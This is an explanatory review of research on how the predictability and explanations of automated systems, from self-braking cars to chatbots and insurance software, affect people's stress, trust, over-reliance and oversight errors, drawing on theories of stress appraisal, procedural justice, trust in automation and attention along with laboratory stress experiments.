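# How predictability and explanation of automated system behaviour affect user stress and trust

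## What predictability, explanation, stress and trust mean here

Automated systems steer cars, monitor aircraft, suggest diagnoses and screen applicants for jobs and loans. The people who use them, supervise them or are judged by them often cannot see how they work. Researchers in psychology, computer science and human factors (the study of how people work with machines) commonly argue that people are calmer, more trusting and make fewer errors when a system behaves consistently and comes with explanations of what it does.

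In February 2022, the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) opened an investigation into Tesla cars that slowed sharply on the highway for no reason their drivers could see. The opening notice, NHTSA's *Unexpected Brake Activation* (2022), lists 354 complaints made over nine months. Owners wrote that the braking came without warning, at random and often several times in one drive. A typical complaint described the car slowing by 10 to 20 miles per hour within one to three seconds, according to the closing report, NHTSA's *Unexpected Brake Activation* (2026). Investigators identified no collisions, and the agency closed the case in June 2026 without ruling out a defect, though it acknowledged that the episodes were "concerning to the drivers". In France, eleven drivers have also taken legal action over cars that braked suddenly, according to Topalidou's *Drivers in France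 take legal action over ‘phantom braking’* (2026).

Koo, Kwac and colleagues (2014), in *Why did my car just do that?*, built a simulated car that braked by itself for hazards. Some drivers heard a voice say "Car is braking", some heard "Obstacle ahead", some heard both in one sentence and some heard nothing. If the highway driver hears "Obstacle ahead" as the car slows, they may feel less alarmed and think better of the system. They may also leave the accelerator alone, which is a mistake if the software has taken a shadow for an object and traffic is closing in from behind. If the car fails to brake for a stopped lorry, a driver used to waiting for the voice may look up too late.

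These reactions correspond to four outcomes: stress, trust, over-reliance and oversight errors. A single message could improve the first two and worsen the others, although the common answer treats all four together. Stress is the bodily and felt response to a demand or threat. It differs from anxiety, which is apprehension about what may happen, and from workload, which is the mental effort a task takes. Over-reliance means accepting a system's output when it is wrong, or leaving the system to handle a task it cannot do. An oversight error is a supervisor's failure to notice or correct a system's mistake in time. It can happen without over-reliance, for instance when a wary supervisor is busy with something else.

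### Predictability

Predictability is how well a user can say in advance what a system will do in a given case. Writers also use the word for a steady success rate, which is better called consistency. A system is consistent if its behaviour or results stay the same over time and across similar cases. For example, an aid that gets 80 of every 100 answers right each week is consistent, and its user can forecast next week's score without knowing which 20 answers will be wrong. Irreducible uncertainty, which consistency cannot remove, is the uncertainty about the next outcome that remains even when the user knows its probability.

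Knowing when a system is likely to err is different from knowing how often it errs. Many of the Tesla complaints described sunny roads with shadows across them. A driver who has noticed that pattern can hold a foot over the accelerator when shadows appear and relax when it is cloudy, even if the car brakes wrongly as often as before. *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004), a review whose vocabulary the field still uses, calls it specificity when trust follows the system's ability at a particular function or moment instead of its average ability.

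A system can give advance notice of its next action even if its error rate varies and the user does not understand the pattern of its errors. A driver who hears "Car is braking" just beforehand can brace for it, even if they could not have predicted it a minute earlier. Evidence that such notice calms people therefore does not show that a steady error rate would also calm them.

### Explanation

An explanation is information offered as a reason for what a system did, will do or recommends. The message "Obstacle ahead" explains one action. A note in the manual that the cameras can mistake shadows for objects explains the system in general, and also helps with future cases. A lender that writes to tell an applicant it refuses anyone below a certain income is explaining a rule it applied to that person. The applicant can then check whether the lender applied the rule correctly, dispute the rule,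 or try to meet it next time.

Researchers use "how" and "why" in different senses, which causes some confusion. For Lee and See, "how" information concerns the algorithms inside the automation and "why" information concerns its designers' purpose. Koo and colleagues use "how" for the message "Car is braking", which gives advance notice without a reason. Their experiment therefore partly compares advance notice with explanation.

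A faithful explanation describes what actually produced the behaviour, rather than just giving a plausible justification. It can still be wrong about the world. If a car brakes because its software mistook a shadow for an obstacle, "Obstacle ahead" faithfully reports the cause of the braking even though there is no obstacle. Conversely, *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026), a review of 22 experiments on AI-assisted decisions, points to work on correct recommendations that come with incorrect explanations.

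### Trust and reliance

Lee and See define trust as the attitude that an agent will help a person reach a goal in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability. Reliance is the behaviour of following a system's advice or leaving a task to it. Trust is calibrated when it matches how well the system performs. Raees and Papangelis call rejecting correct advice "under-reliance", the counterpart of over-reliance.

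Two older terms describe how supervision goes wrong. Automation complacency is monitoring a system less than its risk of failure warrants, and experimenters have looked for it especially where automation performs steadily. Automation bias is acting on wrong automated advice, or failing to act because no advice came. *The Influence of Trust, Self-Confidence and Task Difficulty on Automation Use* (Patton, 2023) makes a distinction that matches the two halves of that definition, between "compliance", which is agreeing with an alarm, and "reliance" in a narrow sense, which is agreeing with an alarm's silence. Frequent false alarms mainly reduce compliance, while missed events mainly reduce reliance on silence.

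### Measuring stress and workload

The simplest way to find out whether people feel anxious is to ask them. Koo and colleagues had 64 students drive the simulated course and then rate, from one to ten, how well various adjectives described their feelings. The researchers combined the ratings for "anxious", "annoyed" and "frustrated" into one index. A driver irritated by the car's spoken messages could get the same score as one frightened by them, so a change in the index is weak evidence of a change in anxiety. A single rating after the drive also combines reactions to many braking events and depends on memory.

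Bodily measures avoid the memory problem but are harder to interpret. Skin conductance rises when arousal activates the sweat glands. *Developing trustworthy artificial intelligence* links a fall in conductance to lower mental load, lower emotional arousal and greater trust, so the same signal has several possible meanings, and boredom could also produce it. Pupils widen with arousal and effort, but also in dim light, which complicates any study with changing scenery. Cortisol, a hormone the adrenal glands release under stress, follows a daily rhythm and peaks in saliva some twenty minutes or more after the event, so it is better suited to measuring stress over a long, demanding session than after a one-second jolt of the brakes.

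Researchers often measure workload with the NASA Task Load Index, on which people give a task six ratings, including mental demand, time pressure, effort and frustration. Because frustration is included, workload scores overlap with stress scores. Task performance can't replace these ratings because, as Patton notes, people below their limit can reach top performance however hard they are working, so only overload shows in their results.

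### Measuring trust, reliance and missed failures

Kohn, de Visser and colleagues (2021), in *Measurement of Trust in Automation*, sort measures of trust into self-report, behaviour and physiology. *From Trust in Automation to Trust in AI in Healthcare* lists recall bias and an imperfect match with actual reliance among the weaknesses of questionnaires. Koo and colleagues took their evidence on trust from ratings of the car as "intelligent", "helpful", "dominant" and "reliable", but a driver could find a car dominant without trusting it. Many standard scales also mix questions about attitude and intention, according to *Psychophysiological markers of trust in automation*. The same article warns against inferring trust from behaviour, because two people can accept the same recommendation, one with confidence and the other with serious doubts.

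Reliance is easier to count, provided the researcher knows which advice was wrong. Of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 16 reported the accuracy of final decisions and eight reported how often people agreed with the AI. Neither measure isolates over-reliance. Even counting how often people accepted wrong answers can mislead, because someone who would have made the same mistake alone did not rely on the aid. To address this, 20 of the experiments had participants answer, see the advice and answer again. Researchers can then count how many people switched from a right answer to a wrong one. Twenty of the 22 experiments tested novices, so the results may not apply to trained staff.

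Data from outside the laboratory are less complete. Chat logs record what users write next, but *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) notes that they mostly do not capture private beliefs or later decisions.

To measure oversight errors, experimenters insert failures into an automated task and record how many the supervisor misses and how long it takes to find the rest. These measures do not show whether a supervisor who missed a failure did not look, looked without understanding, or understood too late. Attitude scores do not identify the cause either. Lee and See recount an experiment by Singh, Molloy and Parasuraman in which people who scored high on a complacency questionnaire detected 53.4% of the failures of a system whose reliability stayed constant, while low scorers detected 18.7%.

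### Why stated trust and observed reliance diverge

Patton collected published correlations between people's stated trust in automation and their use of it. The weighted average was .15, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match, and individual results ran from −.23 to .71. At that average, trust accounts for about 2% of the differences in use between people. Trust was somewhat more closely linked to monitoring (−.31), and people who trusted the automation more monitored it less, but that figure rests on three correlations from two experiments, one with six participants. Patton and Wickens (2024), in *The relationship of trust and dependence*, report that when experimenters made automation more reliable, trust ratings rose twice as fast as use.

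Lee and See give reasons why people's trust in a system may not match their use of it. Beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to behaviour only where circumstances allow. An operator may trust a system but have no time to switch it on, or may find that setting it up takes more effort than it saves. Someone who trusts an aid may also not use it because they trust their own judgement more. Conversely, a heavy workload or an employer's rules can force someone to use a system they distrust.

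People's opinions of a chatbot can also change without a matching change in behaviour. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026), participants discussed five reasoning questions with an assistant. On the first four, it argued for the right answer every time with some participants and for the wrong answer every time with others. On the fifth, it always argued for a wrong answer. Participants who never learned the correct answers gave in on the fifth question 48% of the time after the bad record and 38% after the good one, a difference that could be due to chance. The two groups still differed in how deceptive they rated the assistant.

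Even if trust and reliance correlate weakly across people, one person's reliance may still follow their own trust from moment to moment. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) examines this by collecting a trust rating after each decision and comparing it with what the user does on the next one.

### A worked example

The numbers below are invented. An aid answers 100 questions and gets 80 right. A user accepts or rejects each answer, first without explanations and then with them. A rejection always turns a wrong answer into a right one and a right answer into a wrong one.

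| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted, of 80 | 76 | 79 |
| Wrong answers accepted, of 20 | 14 | 18 |
| All answers accepted, of 100 | 90 | 97 |
| Correct final decisions | 76 + 6 = 82 | 79 + 2 = 81 |

With explanations, the user accepts three more right answers and four more wrong ones, so acceptance rises by seven points and accuracy falls by one. Over-reliance, the share of wrong answers the user accepts, rises from 70% to 90%. The user may well feel calmer and report more trust in this second condition.

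Whether explanations improve accuracy depends on the aid as well as the user. Suppose the acceptance rates stay the same and *p* is the share of answers the aid gets right. Explanations then add 0.0375 × *p* to accuracy because the user rejects fewer right answers, and subtract 0.20 × (1 − *p*) because the user accepts more wrong ones. These effects cancel out when *p* is about 0.84. If the aid is more accurate than that, the same explanations lead the same user to more correct decisions. If accepting a wrong answer does more harm than rejecting a right one, as it may in medicine, the aid must be even more accurate for explanations to be worthwhile.

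Accepting answers at the same rate as the aid is right, a habit known as probability matching, is not enough either. A user who accepted 80 of the 100 answers at random would on average keep 64 right ones and reject 4 wrong ones, for a score of 68. Calibrated trust in the aid as a whole helps little unless the user can also tell its right answers from its wrong ones.

### Operators, everyday users and people subject to decisions

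The outcomes that matter depend on a person's role. Operators and supervisors must watch the system and can overrule it, as the Tesla drivers did when they pressed the accelerator. All four outcomes apply to them, and their oversight errors can injure other people.

A passenger in the same car feels the same deceleration but can do nothing about it. For passengers, the main outcomes are stress, trust and whether they choose to ride again. Everyday chatbot users have more control because they can reject an answer, so they can also over-rely on the chatbot by accepting answers they should reject. But monitoring the system is not their assigned job, and they may have no independent way to check it.

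People may be subject to an automated decision without ever using the system that makes it. For example, an insurer's software might raise a driver's premium because the car's log records frequent hard braking. The driver doesn't take advice from the software or monitor it for failures, but can judge procedural justice, which is the perceived fairness of how the insurer reached the decision, as distinct from the size of the bill. According to uncertainty management theory, people use fair treatment to cope with uncertainty, so fairness should matter most to those who know least about what the system will do next.

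## Theories of why uncertainty, unfairness and inattention matter

People can be uncertain about when something will happen, such as when a car that brakes at random will brake again, or about why it happened, such as why an insurer raised their premium. Psychologists have explained the effects of such uncertainty through theories of stress, fairness and trust, all of which suggest that people do better with a system they can predict and understand. But research on attention suggests that predictability also has a drawback, because people watch a system less when it rarely surprises them.

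### Stress and appraisal

The psychologists Richard Lazarus and Susan Folkman argued that stress depends on how a person appraises an event. People feel stress when an event seems to threaten something they care about and the threat seems greater than their means of dealing with it. *Living in Liquid Times* (Chirumbolo, Callea and Urbini, 2022) reports that Lazarus and Folkman identified novelty, low predictability, ambiguity and uncertainty as features that make a situation more likely to seem threatening. For many people, feeling uncertain is itself a major source of stress, whether or not anything bad happens.

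Predictability can help by giving people time to prepare and letting them know when they are safe. Suppose a car brakes suddenly four times in an hour. Without any warning, the driver has reason to stay tense for the whole hour. If a voice always warns the driver ten seconds beforehand, the driver needs to brace for only 40 seconds in total and can relax while the voice is silent. Psychologists call such a silence a safety signal. The silence loses its value if the voice sometimes fails to give a warning. Experimenters have tested this idea by giving people electric shocks that were easier or harder to predict.

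The benefit of a warning also depends on what the person can do in response, so it should help a driver more than a passenger. Explanations can raise stress if they reveal a danger that the user cannot counter. A driver who learns that the car's cameras mistake shadows for objects may feel better prepared, or may start to dread driving in sunlight.

People differ in how well they tolerate uncertainty. According to Chirumbolo and colleagues, those who tolerate it poorly tend to see all ambiguous situations as threatening, so the same erratic system should distress them more. The researchers surveyed 357 workers and found that those who felt less secure in their jobs reported more burnout and less job satisfaction. A general sense that life was uncertain statistically accounted for the whole link. But a single survey cannot show which came first, and burnout may make workers see their lives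 as more uncertain. The finding may also not apply to automated systems, because worry about a job lasts much longer than worry about what a car will do next.

Appraisal theory is less informative about the other three outcomes, but it suggests that people who doubt their ability to cope may hand a task to a system they would otherwise question. If so, making them feel more capable could reduce over-reliance as well as stress.

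### Procedural justice

The insurer's customer has a different problem, because the insurer has already made its decision. In the 1970s, the psychologist John Thibaut and the lawyer Laurens Walker studied what makes people accept someone else's decision about them. They compared court procedures and distinguished control over the process, such as choosing what evidence to present, from control over the outcome. People were willing to let a judge decide as long as they could present their own case. Thibaut and Walker thought this was because people who control the evidence expect a better result. An insurer could offer this kind of control by letting customers submit dashcam footage before it sets the premium.

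In 1980, the psychologist Gerald Leventhal proposed six rules by which people judge a procedure:

- **Consistency:** it treats people alike and stays the same over time.
- **Bias suppression:** it keeps out the decision-maker's self-interest and prejudices.
- **Accuracy:** it uses good information.
- **Correctability:** it offers a way to put mistakes right.
- **Representativeness:** it takes account of the concerns of everyone it affects.
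- **Ethicality:** it meets basic moral standards.

Software can follow the consistency rule perfectly and still break the others. If the insurer's program raises the premium of every customer whose car often brakes hard, it treats them all alike, including those whose cars braked by themselves. Consistency also does not make the decision predictable to customers who do not know that hard braking raises premiums.

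An explanation helps with accuracy and correctability only if it gives the real basis for the decision. If the insurer cites the customer's braking when the program used their postcode, the customer will dispute the braking data instead of the use of the postcode.

E. Allan Lind and Tom Tyler argued in 1988 that people also care about procedures because they infer their standing in a group from how its authorities treat them. Someone who gets a hearing and a polite answer learns that the authority regards them as a full member. This would explain why people value "voice", the chance to give their opinion, even when it cannot change the result. In a 1990 experiment by Lind, Ruth Kanfer and Christopher Earley, people who could speak only after the experimenter had made the decision found the procedure fairer than people who could not speak at all, and those who could speak beforehand found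 it fairer still. It is less clear that typing into a form read by software conveys any respect.

Procedural justice theory therefore predicts that people will be less angry, trust more and protest less when they have a say and can correct mistakes. Fewer protests are good if the decision is right, but in the insurance case the customer may be the only person who knows that the car braked by itself. If a polite and plausible letter persuades the customer not to appeal, the insurer's staff may never find the error.

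### Fairness under uncertainty

People who depend on an authority can rarely check whether it deserves their trust. According to fairness heuristic theory, which Lind and Kees van den Bos helped develop, they use how fairly it treats them as a shortcut for deciding whether to trust it. Van den Bos and Miedema (2000), in *Toward understanding why fairness matters*, reasoned that people should therefore need fairness most when they are uncertain about something important, and tested this by having people think about their own deaths. Uncertainty management theory extended the idea from death to uncertainty in general.

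Van den Bos's *Uncertainty management* (2001) reports the original experiments on uncertainty itself. Some participants first answered two questions about what they think and feel when they are uncertain. All participants then reacted to a fair or unfair procedure, and its fairness had a stronger effect on the feelings of those who had answered the questions. The questions gave them no information about the procedure, so the difference presumably came from their state of mind.

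This result does not show why fairness mattered more. Another paper by van den Bos (2001), *Reactions to perceived fairness*, found that reminders of death also strengthened the effect of fairness on negative feelings, and one of its two experiments suggested that self-esteem was responsible. In that case, fair treatment might help by supporting people's self-esteem rather than by reducing their uncertainty.

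*Real personal uncertainty induced by means of task-related feedback* (2011) reports two experiments that replaced the written questions with actual setbacks. In the first, 145 students at Utrecht University spent ten minutes pressing keys as circles on a screen turned black. The experimenters told half the students that they were among the worst 7% and the other half that they were among the best 7%. The computer then either asked for their opinion about a second task or told them that the experimenter was not interested in their opinion. On a scale from one to seven, students rated their treatment at 5.25 on average if they had been asked for their opinion and 3.77 if they had not.

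Having a say made more difference to the students who thought they had done badly. They found having no say less fair than the successful students did, but the two groups did not differ when the computer asked for their views. This suggests that refusing people a say does more harm than offering one does good. However, the students who thought they had failed rated their uncertainty at only 2.94 out of seven, compared with 2.35 for the others. The bad news may also have put them in a worse mood, but it did not lower their self-esteem, which counts against the self-esteem explanation.

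The second experiment gives weaker support than the paper's conclusion implies. Each of 123 students solved puzzles opposite an actor who either kept pace with them or worked faster, which made them less certain. Having a say raised fairness ratings by 2.06 points (from 3.54 to 5.60) among students whose partner kept pace, but by 1.03 points (from 4.55 to 5.58) among those whose partner was faster. On average, the less certain students cared less about having a say, which is the opposite of the theory's basic prediction. The paper still counts the experiment as support because the effect depended on temperament. Among the less certain students, those who usually react intensely to events found having no say less fair and were angrier about it. The theory may therefore describe some people better than others.

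The theory also implies that fair treatment makes people less uncertain. *Reducing Uncertainty by Fairness Information* (Gijsberts, 2009), a student thesis at Utrecht, tested this by drawing participants' attention to fairness and found no effect on their uncertainty. One null result does not refute the theory, but it leaves the proposed mechanism without direct support.

Van den Bos and Lind later narrowed the theory to personal uncertainty, which means doubt about oneself, one's view of the world or how the two fit together. *Dealing with Uncertain Situations*, a review, distinguishes this from uncertainty due to missing knowledge and uncertainty about events that are still undetermined. A driver who wonders whether the car will brake at the next bridge lacks knowledge about the car, while a job applicant rejected by screening software may begin to doubt their own ability. The narrower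 theory predicts that fair treatment will matter a great deal to the applicant, but gives little reason to expect it to calm the driver.

### Trust in automation

In the 1980s and 1990s, Bonnie Muir adapted a theory of trust between romantic partners to explain how operators come to trust machines. Jieun Lee's *A Study on Human Trust in Machine under Supervisory Control* (2020) describes the theory's three parts. Predictability is the perceived consistency of a machine's actions, dependability is how far the operator can count on the machine as a whole, and faith is the expectation that it will handle situations it has not yet encountered. Muir expected trust to rest first on predictability, then on dependability, and finally on faith. If so, operators could not develop the later kinds of trust in a machine that behaves erratically at first.

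Muir and Neville Moray used a simulated dairy in 1996 to test whether trust in automation rests first on predictability, then on dependability and finally on faith. Operators had to heat milk to a set temperature range while controlling a pump by hand or leaving it on automatic. They then rated the pump's qualities and their overall trust in it. The results showed the reverse order, with ratings of faith best predicting overall trust at first, followed by dependability and finally predictability. Lee and See attribute this to the operators having read a description of the automation's purpose before they had much experience of its performance. In their view, trust depends on whatever information people have and does not develop in fixed stages.

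Jieun Lee repeated the dairy experiment with twelve students and found a third pattern. Dependability was the best predictor of trust at all four points she examined, accounting for 86% to 92% of the differences in trust. However, the analysis covered only nine students, because three let the plant crash. At two of the points, ratings of predictability and dependability were also too closely related for the analysis to separate them well. In her later experiment with engineering students, faith became the best predictor once they understood how every part of the plant worked. That fits the idea that explanations help people form expectations about new situations, though it does not show that those expectations are correct.

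Lee and See replace Muir's stages with three kinds of information about automation. Performance is what it does and has done, process is how it works, and purpose is why its designers built it. A driver might know that the car braked safely yesterday, that it detects objects with cameras, or that its makers designed it for motorways. People can infer one kind of information from another, and trust based on several kinds is more stable than trust based on one. Conflicts between the kinds damage trust, as when a car that is supposed to prevent collisions brakes on an empty road.

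Predictability matters in this model even when the automation is faulty. Lee and See report that a small fault with unpredictable results reduced trust more than a large but constant one. An operator can correct for a constant fault, such as a pump that always delivers 10% too much, by asking for less. Jieun Lee did not reproduce this result. On average, trust did not differ reliably between pumps that were exact, pumps that ran 10% high and pumps that varied at random. But the random errors were typically only about 2% of the target, so the operators may not have noticed them.

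Trust also takes time to recover after a fault. In work that Lee and See describe, a fault's effect on trust was largest immediately and then faded exponentially. If a fault lowers trust by *D*, the loss remaining after time *t* is roughly *D* × e^(−*t*/τ), where the constant τ (tau) sets the speed of recovery. If τ is ten minutes, for example, 37% of the loss remains after ten minutes and 5% after half an hour. Equations of this kind accounted for 60% to 86% of the variation in operators' reliance.

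Reliance in turn affects trust. People who distrust a system switch it off and so see little evidence that might change their minds. People who trust it highly may monitor it less and miss occasional faults, so their trust can keep growing. Making a system more predictable should therefore raise trust without necessarily calibrating it. An explanation should lower trust if it reveals that the system's method does not suit the task.

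### Attention

Parasuraman and Riley (1997) described how over-reliance on automation can lead to monitoring failures, and listed reliability and consistency among the factors that affect how well people monitor. Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, explained automation complacency and automation bias with a single model. In this model, people have limited attention, so they move it from whatever seems safe to whatever seems to need it.

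Complacency begins when a supervisor has several tasks and the automated one goes well. The supervisor looks at it less and spends more time on the manual ones. Nothing bad happens, which seems to confirm that looking less was safe. When the automation fails, the supervisor may be looking elsewhere. Automation bias works similarly when someone accepts advice without giving enough attention to the evidence behind it. They may even look at contrary evidence without taking it in. Noticing a failure can interrupt the process by making the system seem less safe.

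This model fits the finding that complacency appears when people have several tasks at once. Lee and See cite an experiment in which people whose only job was to monitor automation found almost all its failures, unlike people who monitored consistently reliable automation while doing other work. Parasuraman and Manzey found complacency in experts as well as novices, and concluded that simple practice does not remove it. Training and instructions do not prevent automation bias either, so a manual that tells drivers to stay alert is unlikely to be enough. Handing the task back may work better. In another experiment that Lee and See describe, ten minutes of manual control substantially improved people's detection of later failures.

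The risk should be greatest when automation first fails after a long run of success. *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation*, by Wickens, Clegg and colleagues, studied these first failures and linked incorrect advice to automation bias and missing advice to complacency. Other researchers use "automation bias" for both.

Monitoring a reliable system less may sometimes be sensible. Lee and See mention Moray's view that operators may be striking the best balance between the effort of monitoring and the chance of failure. Suppose a check has probability *p* of finding a failure, finding it would prevent a loss *L*, and neglecting other work to make the check causes a loss *c*. The check is worthwhile only if *p* × *L* is greater than *c*, so supervisors should check less often as failures become rarer, and they are complacent only if they check less than this rule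 justifies.

The same argument affects how to count oversight errors. A wary supervisor might miss five of the 50 failures a system has in 1,000 hours. A better system might fail only once in that time, but its relaxed supervisor might miss 70% of failures. The share of failures missed then rises from 10% to 70%, while the expected number missed per 1,000 hours falls from 5 to 0.7. Greater reliability makes the supervisor worse at monitoring but makes the whole arrangement safer, unless the rare failures are much more harmful.

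### Why a calmer user may miss more failures

Stress depends largely on what people expect to happen, but detecting a failure depends on where they look. If a car announces every hazard for six months, its driver learns that silence means safety. That expectation lowers stress and raises trust, as the theories of stress and trust predict. It also leads the driver to look at the road less often while the voice is silent, as the theory of attention predicts, so the driver may look up too late if the car misses a stopped lorry.

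Explanations could avoid this conflict if they show people when to look. An "Obstacle ahead" alert directs the driver's eyes to the road, but only when the car has detected something. A warning that the cameras work poorly in low sun prompts the driver to look when the car may miss an obstacle, though it may make the driver less comfortable for a few minutes.

The table shows what each theory predicts when a system becomes more predictable and explains its behaviour. The theories of stress, fairness and trust mostly predict improvement, while the attention model predicts better monitoring only if the system does not make its supervisor complacent. Several of the predictions about over-reliance and oversight errors extend theories that psychologists developed for other purposes.

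| Theory | Stress | Trust | Over-reliance | Oversight errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stress and appraisal | Falls if the user can act on the information | No direct prediction | Falls if users feel more able to cope themselves | Fall if stress was taking up attention |
| Procedural justice | Anger falls if people have a say and can correct mistakes | Rises | No direct prediction, though people may accept wrong decisions | Fall if people report mistakes, but rise if they stop appealing |
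| Fairness heuristic and uncertainty management | Anger falls, especially among people unsure of themselves | Rises, especially if people cannot check the authority | May rise if fair treatment replaces evidence of accuracy | No direct prediction |
| Trust in automation | No direct prediction | Rises with predictability, and explanations can bring it closer to the system's ability | Falls if trust becomes better calibrated | Fall if users know when to distrust the system |
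| Attention | No direct prediction | No direct prediction | Rises after a long run without noticed failures | Supervisors miss a larger share of failures unless something tells them when to look |

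## Laboratory measurements of stress under unpredictability

Animals seem to benefit from safety signals, as appraisal theory suggests people do. *The Influence of Predictability and Controllability on Stress Responses* describes an experiment by Weiss in which rats that could not prevent electric shocks had raised stress hormones and damaged stomach walls. Rats that saw a light before each shock showed about as little stress as rats that received no shocks, apparently because they knew they were safe while the light was off.

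Rats that could prevent the shocks by turning a wheel also showed little stress, but that may be because they received fewer shocks. The review *From helplessness to controllability* therefore counts only experiments in which animals with and without control receive physically identical shocks. In the 2026 rat experiment *Coping with stress produces differential systemic and brain corticosterone patterns*, one rat could end each of 100 shocks by turning a wheel, a second received matching shocks whatever it did, and a third stayed in its cage. *Restoring Psychology's Role in Peptic Ulcer* describes a similar comparison for predictability, in which two groups of animals went through the same series of stressful events but only one group got a short warning before each. The warned animals were later less vulnerable to stomach ulcers.

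Predictability and control can occur separately, as *Animal models of major depression* points out, and either can be enough to reduce helplessness. A driver who can override a car that brakes at random has control without predictability, while a passenger who hears a warning before the car brakes can predict the braking but not control it.

A warning may not be enough to prevent stress if the animal cannot avoid the shock. The article that recounts Weiss's work is about virtual fences, automated systems that keep livestock in place with a sound followed by a shock. The researchers gave two groups of animals unavoidable shocks that always followed a sound. One of the groups still showed more stress than animals that received no shocks. No group received shocks without the sound, so the experiment cannot show how much the warning helped.

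### Guessing which rock hides a snake

These experiments mostly compare full warning with none, but the user of an automated system usually has some idea of what it will do. De Berker, Rutledge and colleagues (2016), in *Computations of uncertainty mediate acute stress responses in humans*, studied the cases in between. They showed 45 volunteers one of two rocks on a screen and asked them to guess whether there was a snake under it. Every snake came with a painful shock to the left hand. Correct guesses earned five pence each but did not prevent shocks, so participants could learn to predict the pain without being able to control it.

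Each participant completed 320 trials. In some stretches, one rock hid a snake 90% of the time and the other 10%. In others, the odds were 70% and 30%, or 50% for both. The odds changed every 26 to 38 trials without warning, so participants had to keep learning. They guessed correctly 68% of the time on average and rated their stress 65 times.

The researchers wanted to separate three kinds of uncertainty. Suppose a car sometimes brakes by itself at bridges. A driver who knows that it brakes at half of them still doesn't know whether it will brake at the next one, which is irreducible uncertainty. A new owner who has crossed only three bridges doesn't know how often the car brakes, which is estimation uncertainty. If the manufacturer keeps updating the software, the driver may also be unsure how quickly the odds are changing, which is volatility uncertainty.

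People cannot easily report these three quantities, so de Berker and colleagues inferred them from the guesses. Their learning model has three levels: a prediction for the current trial, an estimate of the odds behind it, and an estimate of how unstable those odds are. After each trial, the model compares the prediction with the outcome and updates the estimates, making larger changes when the estimate of the odds is less certain. The researchers fitted the model to each person separately because some people change their minds faster than others. The model explained the guesses better than two simpler learning models.

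If *p* is the probability that a participant gives to a shock, irreducible uncertainty is:

*p* × (1 − *p*)

This equals 0.25 when *p* is 0.5, 0.21 when *p* is 0.7 and 0.09 when *p* is 0.9. It is also 0.09 when *p* is 0.1, because a shock with a 10% chance of occurring is as predictable as one with a 90% chance.

Participants reported the most stress when irreducible uncertainty was highest, after the analysis allowed for their previous rating and the number of shocks since then. A 50% chance of a shock therefore predicted more stress than a 90% chance. However, the shocks themselves also raised stress, and a 90% chance brings more of them, so the result does not mean that people would prefer a 90% chance.

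The researchers compared irreducible uncertainty with estimation uncertainty, volatility uncertainty and recent surprise as explanations of people's stress ratings. Irreducible uncertainty was the best explanation for an estimated 41% of people, and there was an 85% probability that it was the best explanation for more people than any of the others, though its lead was narrow. Other people's stress may depend more on not knowing the odds or on how unstable the odds seem.

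Participants' estimates of the odds predicted their stress better than the true odds did. If the same holds for cars, learning when a car tends to brake should reduce its driver's stress. Suppose a car brakes at half of all bridges, and half of all bridges are in shadow. For a driver who has noticed only how often the car brakes, irreducible uncertainty is 0.25 at every bridge. If the driver learns that the car brakes at 90% of shadowed bridges and 10% of sunny ones, irreducible uncertainty falls to 0.09 at both kinds of bridge, even though the car brakes as often as before.

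The formula leaves out how bad the event is, which did not matter in the experiment because every shock had the same strength. For a failure that happens once in 1,000 trips, irreducible uncertainty is only about 0.001. This may help explain why people relax around automation that rarely fails, even if a failure could kill someone.

### What the body showed

Cortisol in saliva samples from 20 of the participants rose above baseline 20 minutes after the first shocks, confirming that the task was stressful. The researchers also tracked stress from trial to trial by recording skin conductance in 37 people and, using pictures of matched brightness, pupil width in 22.

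Pupils were wider throughout trials with high irreducible uncertainty, and widened further about two seconds after a surprising outcome. Skin conductance followed a similar but slower course, and its link with uncertainty was weaker. Both measures were already higher at the start of uncertain trials, before a rock appeared. Participants could be uncertain that early because the two rocks had opposite odds, so the uncertainty, *p* × (1 − *p*), was the same whichever rock appeared.

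People whose stress ratings rose more with uncertainty also tended to show larger changes in pupil size (*r* = 0.52) and skin conductance (*r* = 0.38). But people with larger pupil responses did not tend to have larger skin conductance responses, so a study that records only one of the two could rank people's stress responses differently from a study that records only the other.

### Stress and performance

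Participants whose stress tracked uncertainty more closely made better guesses. The correlation between this tracking and performance was 0.37 for stress ratings and 0.62 for pupil responses. The second figure comes from 22 people, so the true value could plausibly lie between about 0.3 and 0.8. De Berker and colleagues suggest that stress may help people learn when they face an uncertain threat.

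If that is right, a supervisor who becomes uneasy when a system enters unfamiliar conditions may be quicker to notice that its behaviour has changed, and keeping supervisors calm at all times could remove that benefit. The review *Human Factors Considerations and Metrics in Shared Space Human-Robot Collaboration* similarly warns against treating minimal anxiety as the ideal, because very low and very high levels can both lead to unwanted behaviour.

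But the experiment does not show that supervisors should be more stressed. Participants' average stress had no relationship with their performance, so any benefit came from being stressed at the right moments. The researchers also did not change anyone's stress to see whether their guesses improved, so good learners may simply have known better when to worry. The method itself could also have produced some of the correlation. The model inferred uncertainty from people's guesses, so if someone guessed carelessly, its estimates would be poor and match that person's stress less well.

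The task also differs from supervising automation, because participants had to make a prediction every few seconds and a snake was impossible to miss. Someone who monitors a reliable system may go hours without making a decision, and their main difficulty is noticing that something has gone wrong.

### Uncertain falls

Researchers have since tried threats other than shocks. In *Uncertain Drop vs. Socially Evaluated Cold Pressor*, Wang, Sun and colleagues (2026) had 48 students stand on a trapdoor three times, for up to two minutes each time. The students knew they might fall 75 centimetres onto a mat, but not when. The trapdoor opened after 30 seconds the first time, after 90 seconds the second and not at all the third. In another session, the same students held one hand in ice water for up to four minutes while a camera filmed them and two stern researchers took notes.

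The students reported more stress and anxiety in the trapdoor test than in the cold water test, and their heart rate and cortisol were higher. Skin conductance rose only with the trapdoor. Wang and colleagues attribute the difference partly to uncertainty, but a fall differs from cold water in many other ways. The students also stood for one test and sat for the other, which affects heart rate. A better test of uncertainty would compare the same trapdoor with and without a countdown.

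*Emotional, physiological, biochemical, and behavioral responses to acute stress and uncertainty*, a study of military personnel, found mixed evidence that its threat of shock had stressed participants as intended. It also notes that such experiments have no standard procedure, which may help explain why their findings conflict.

### Robots that move unpredictably

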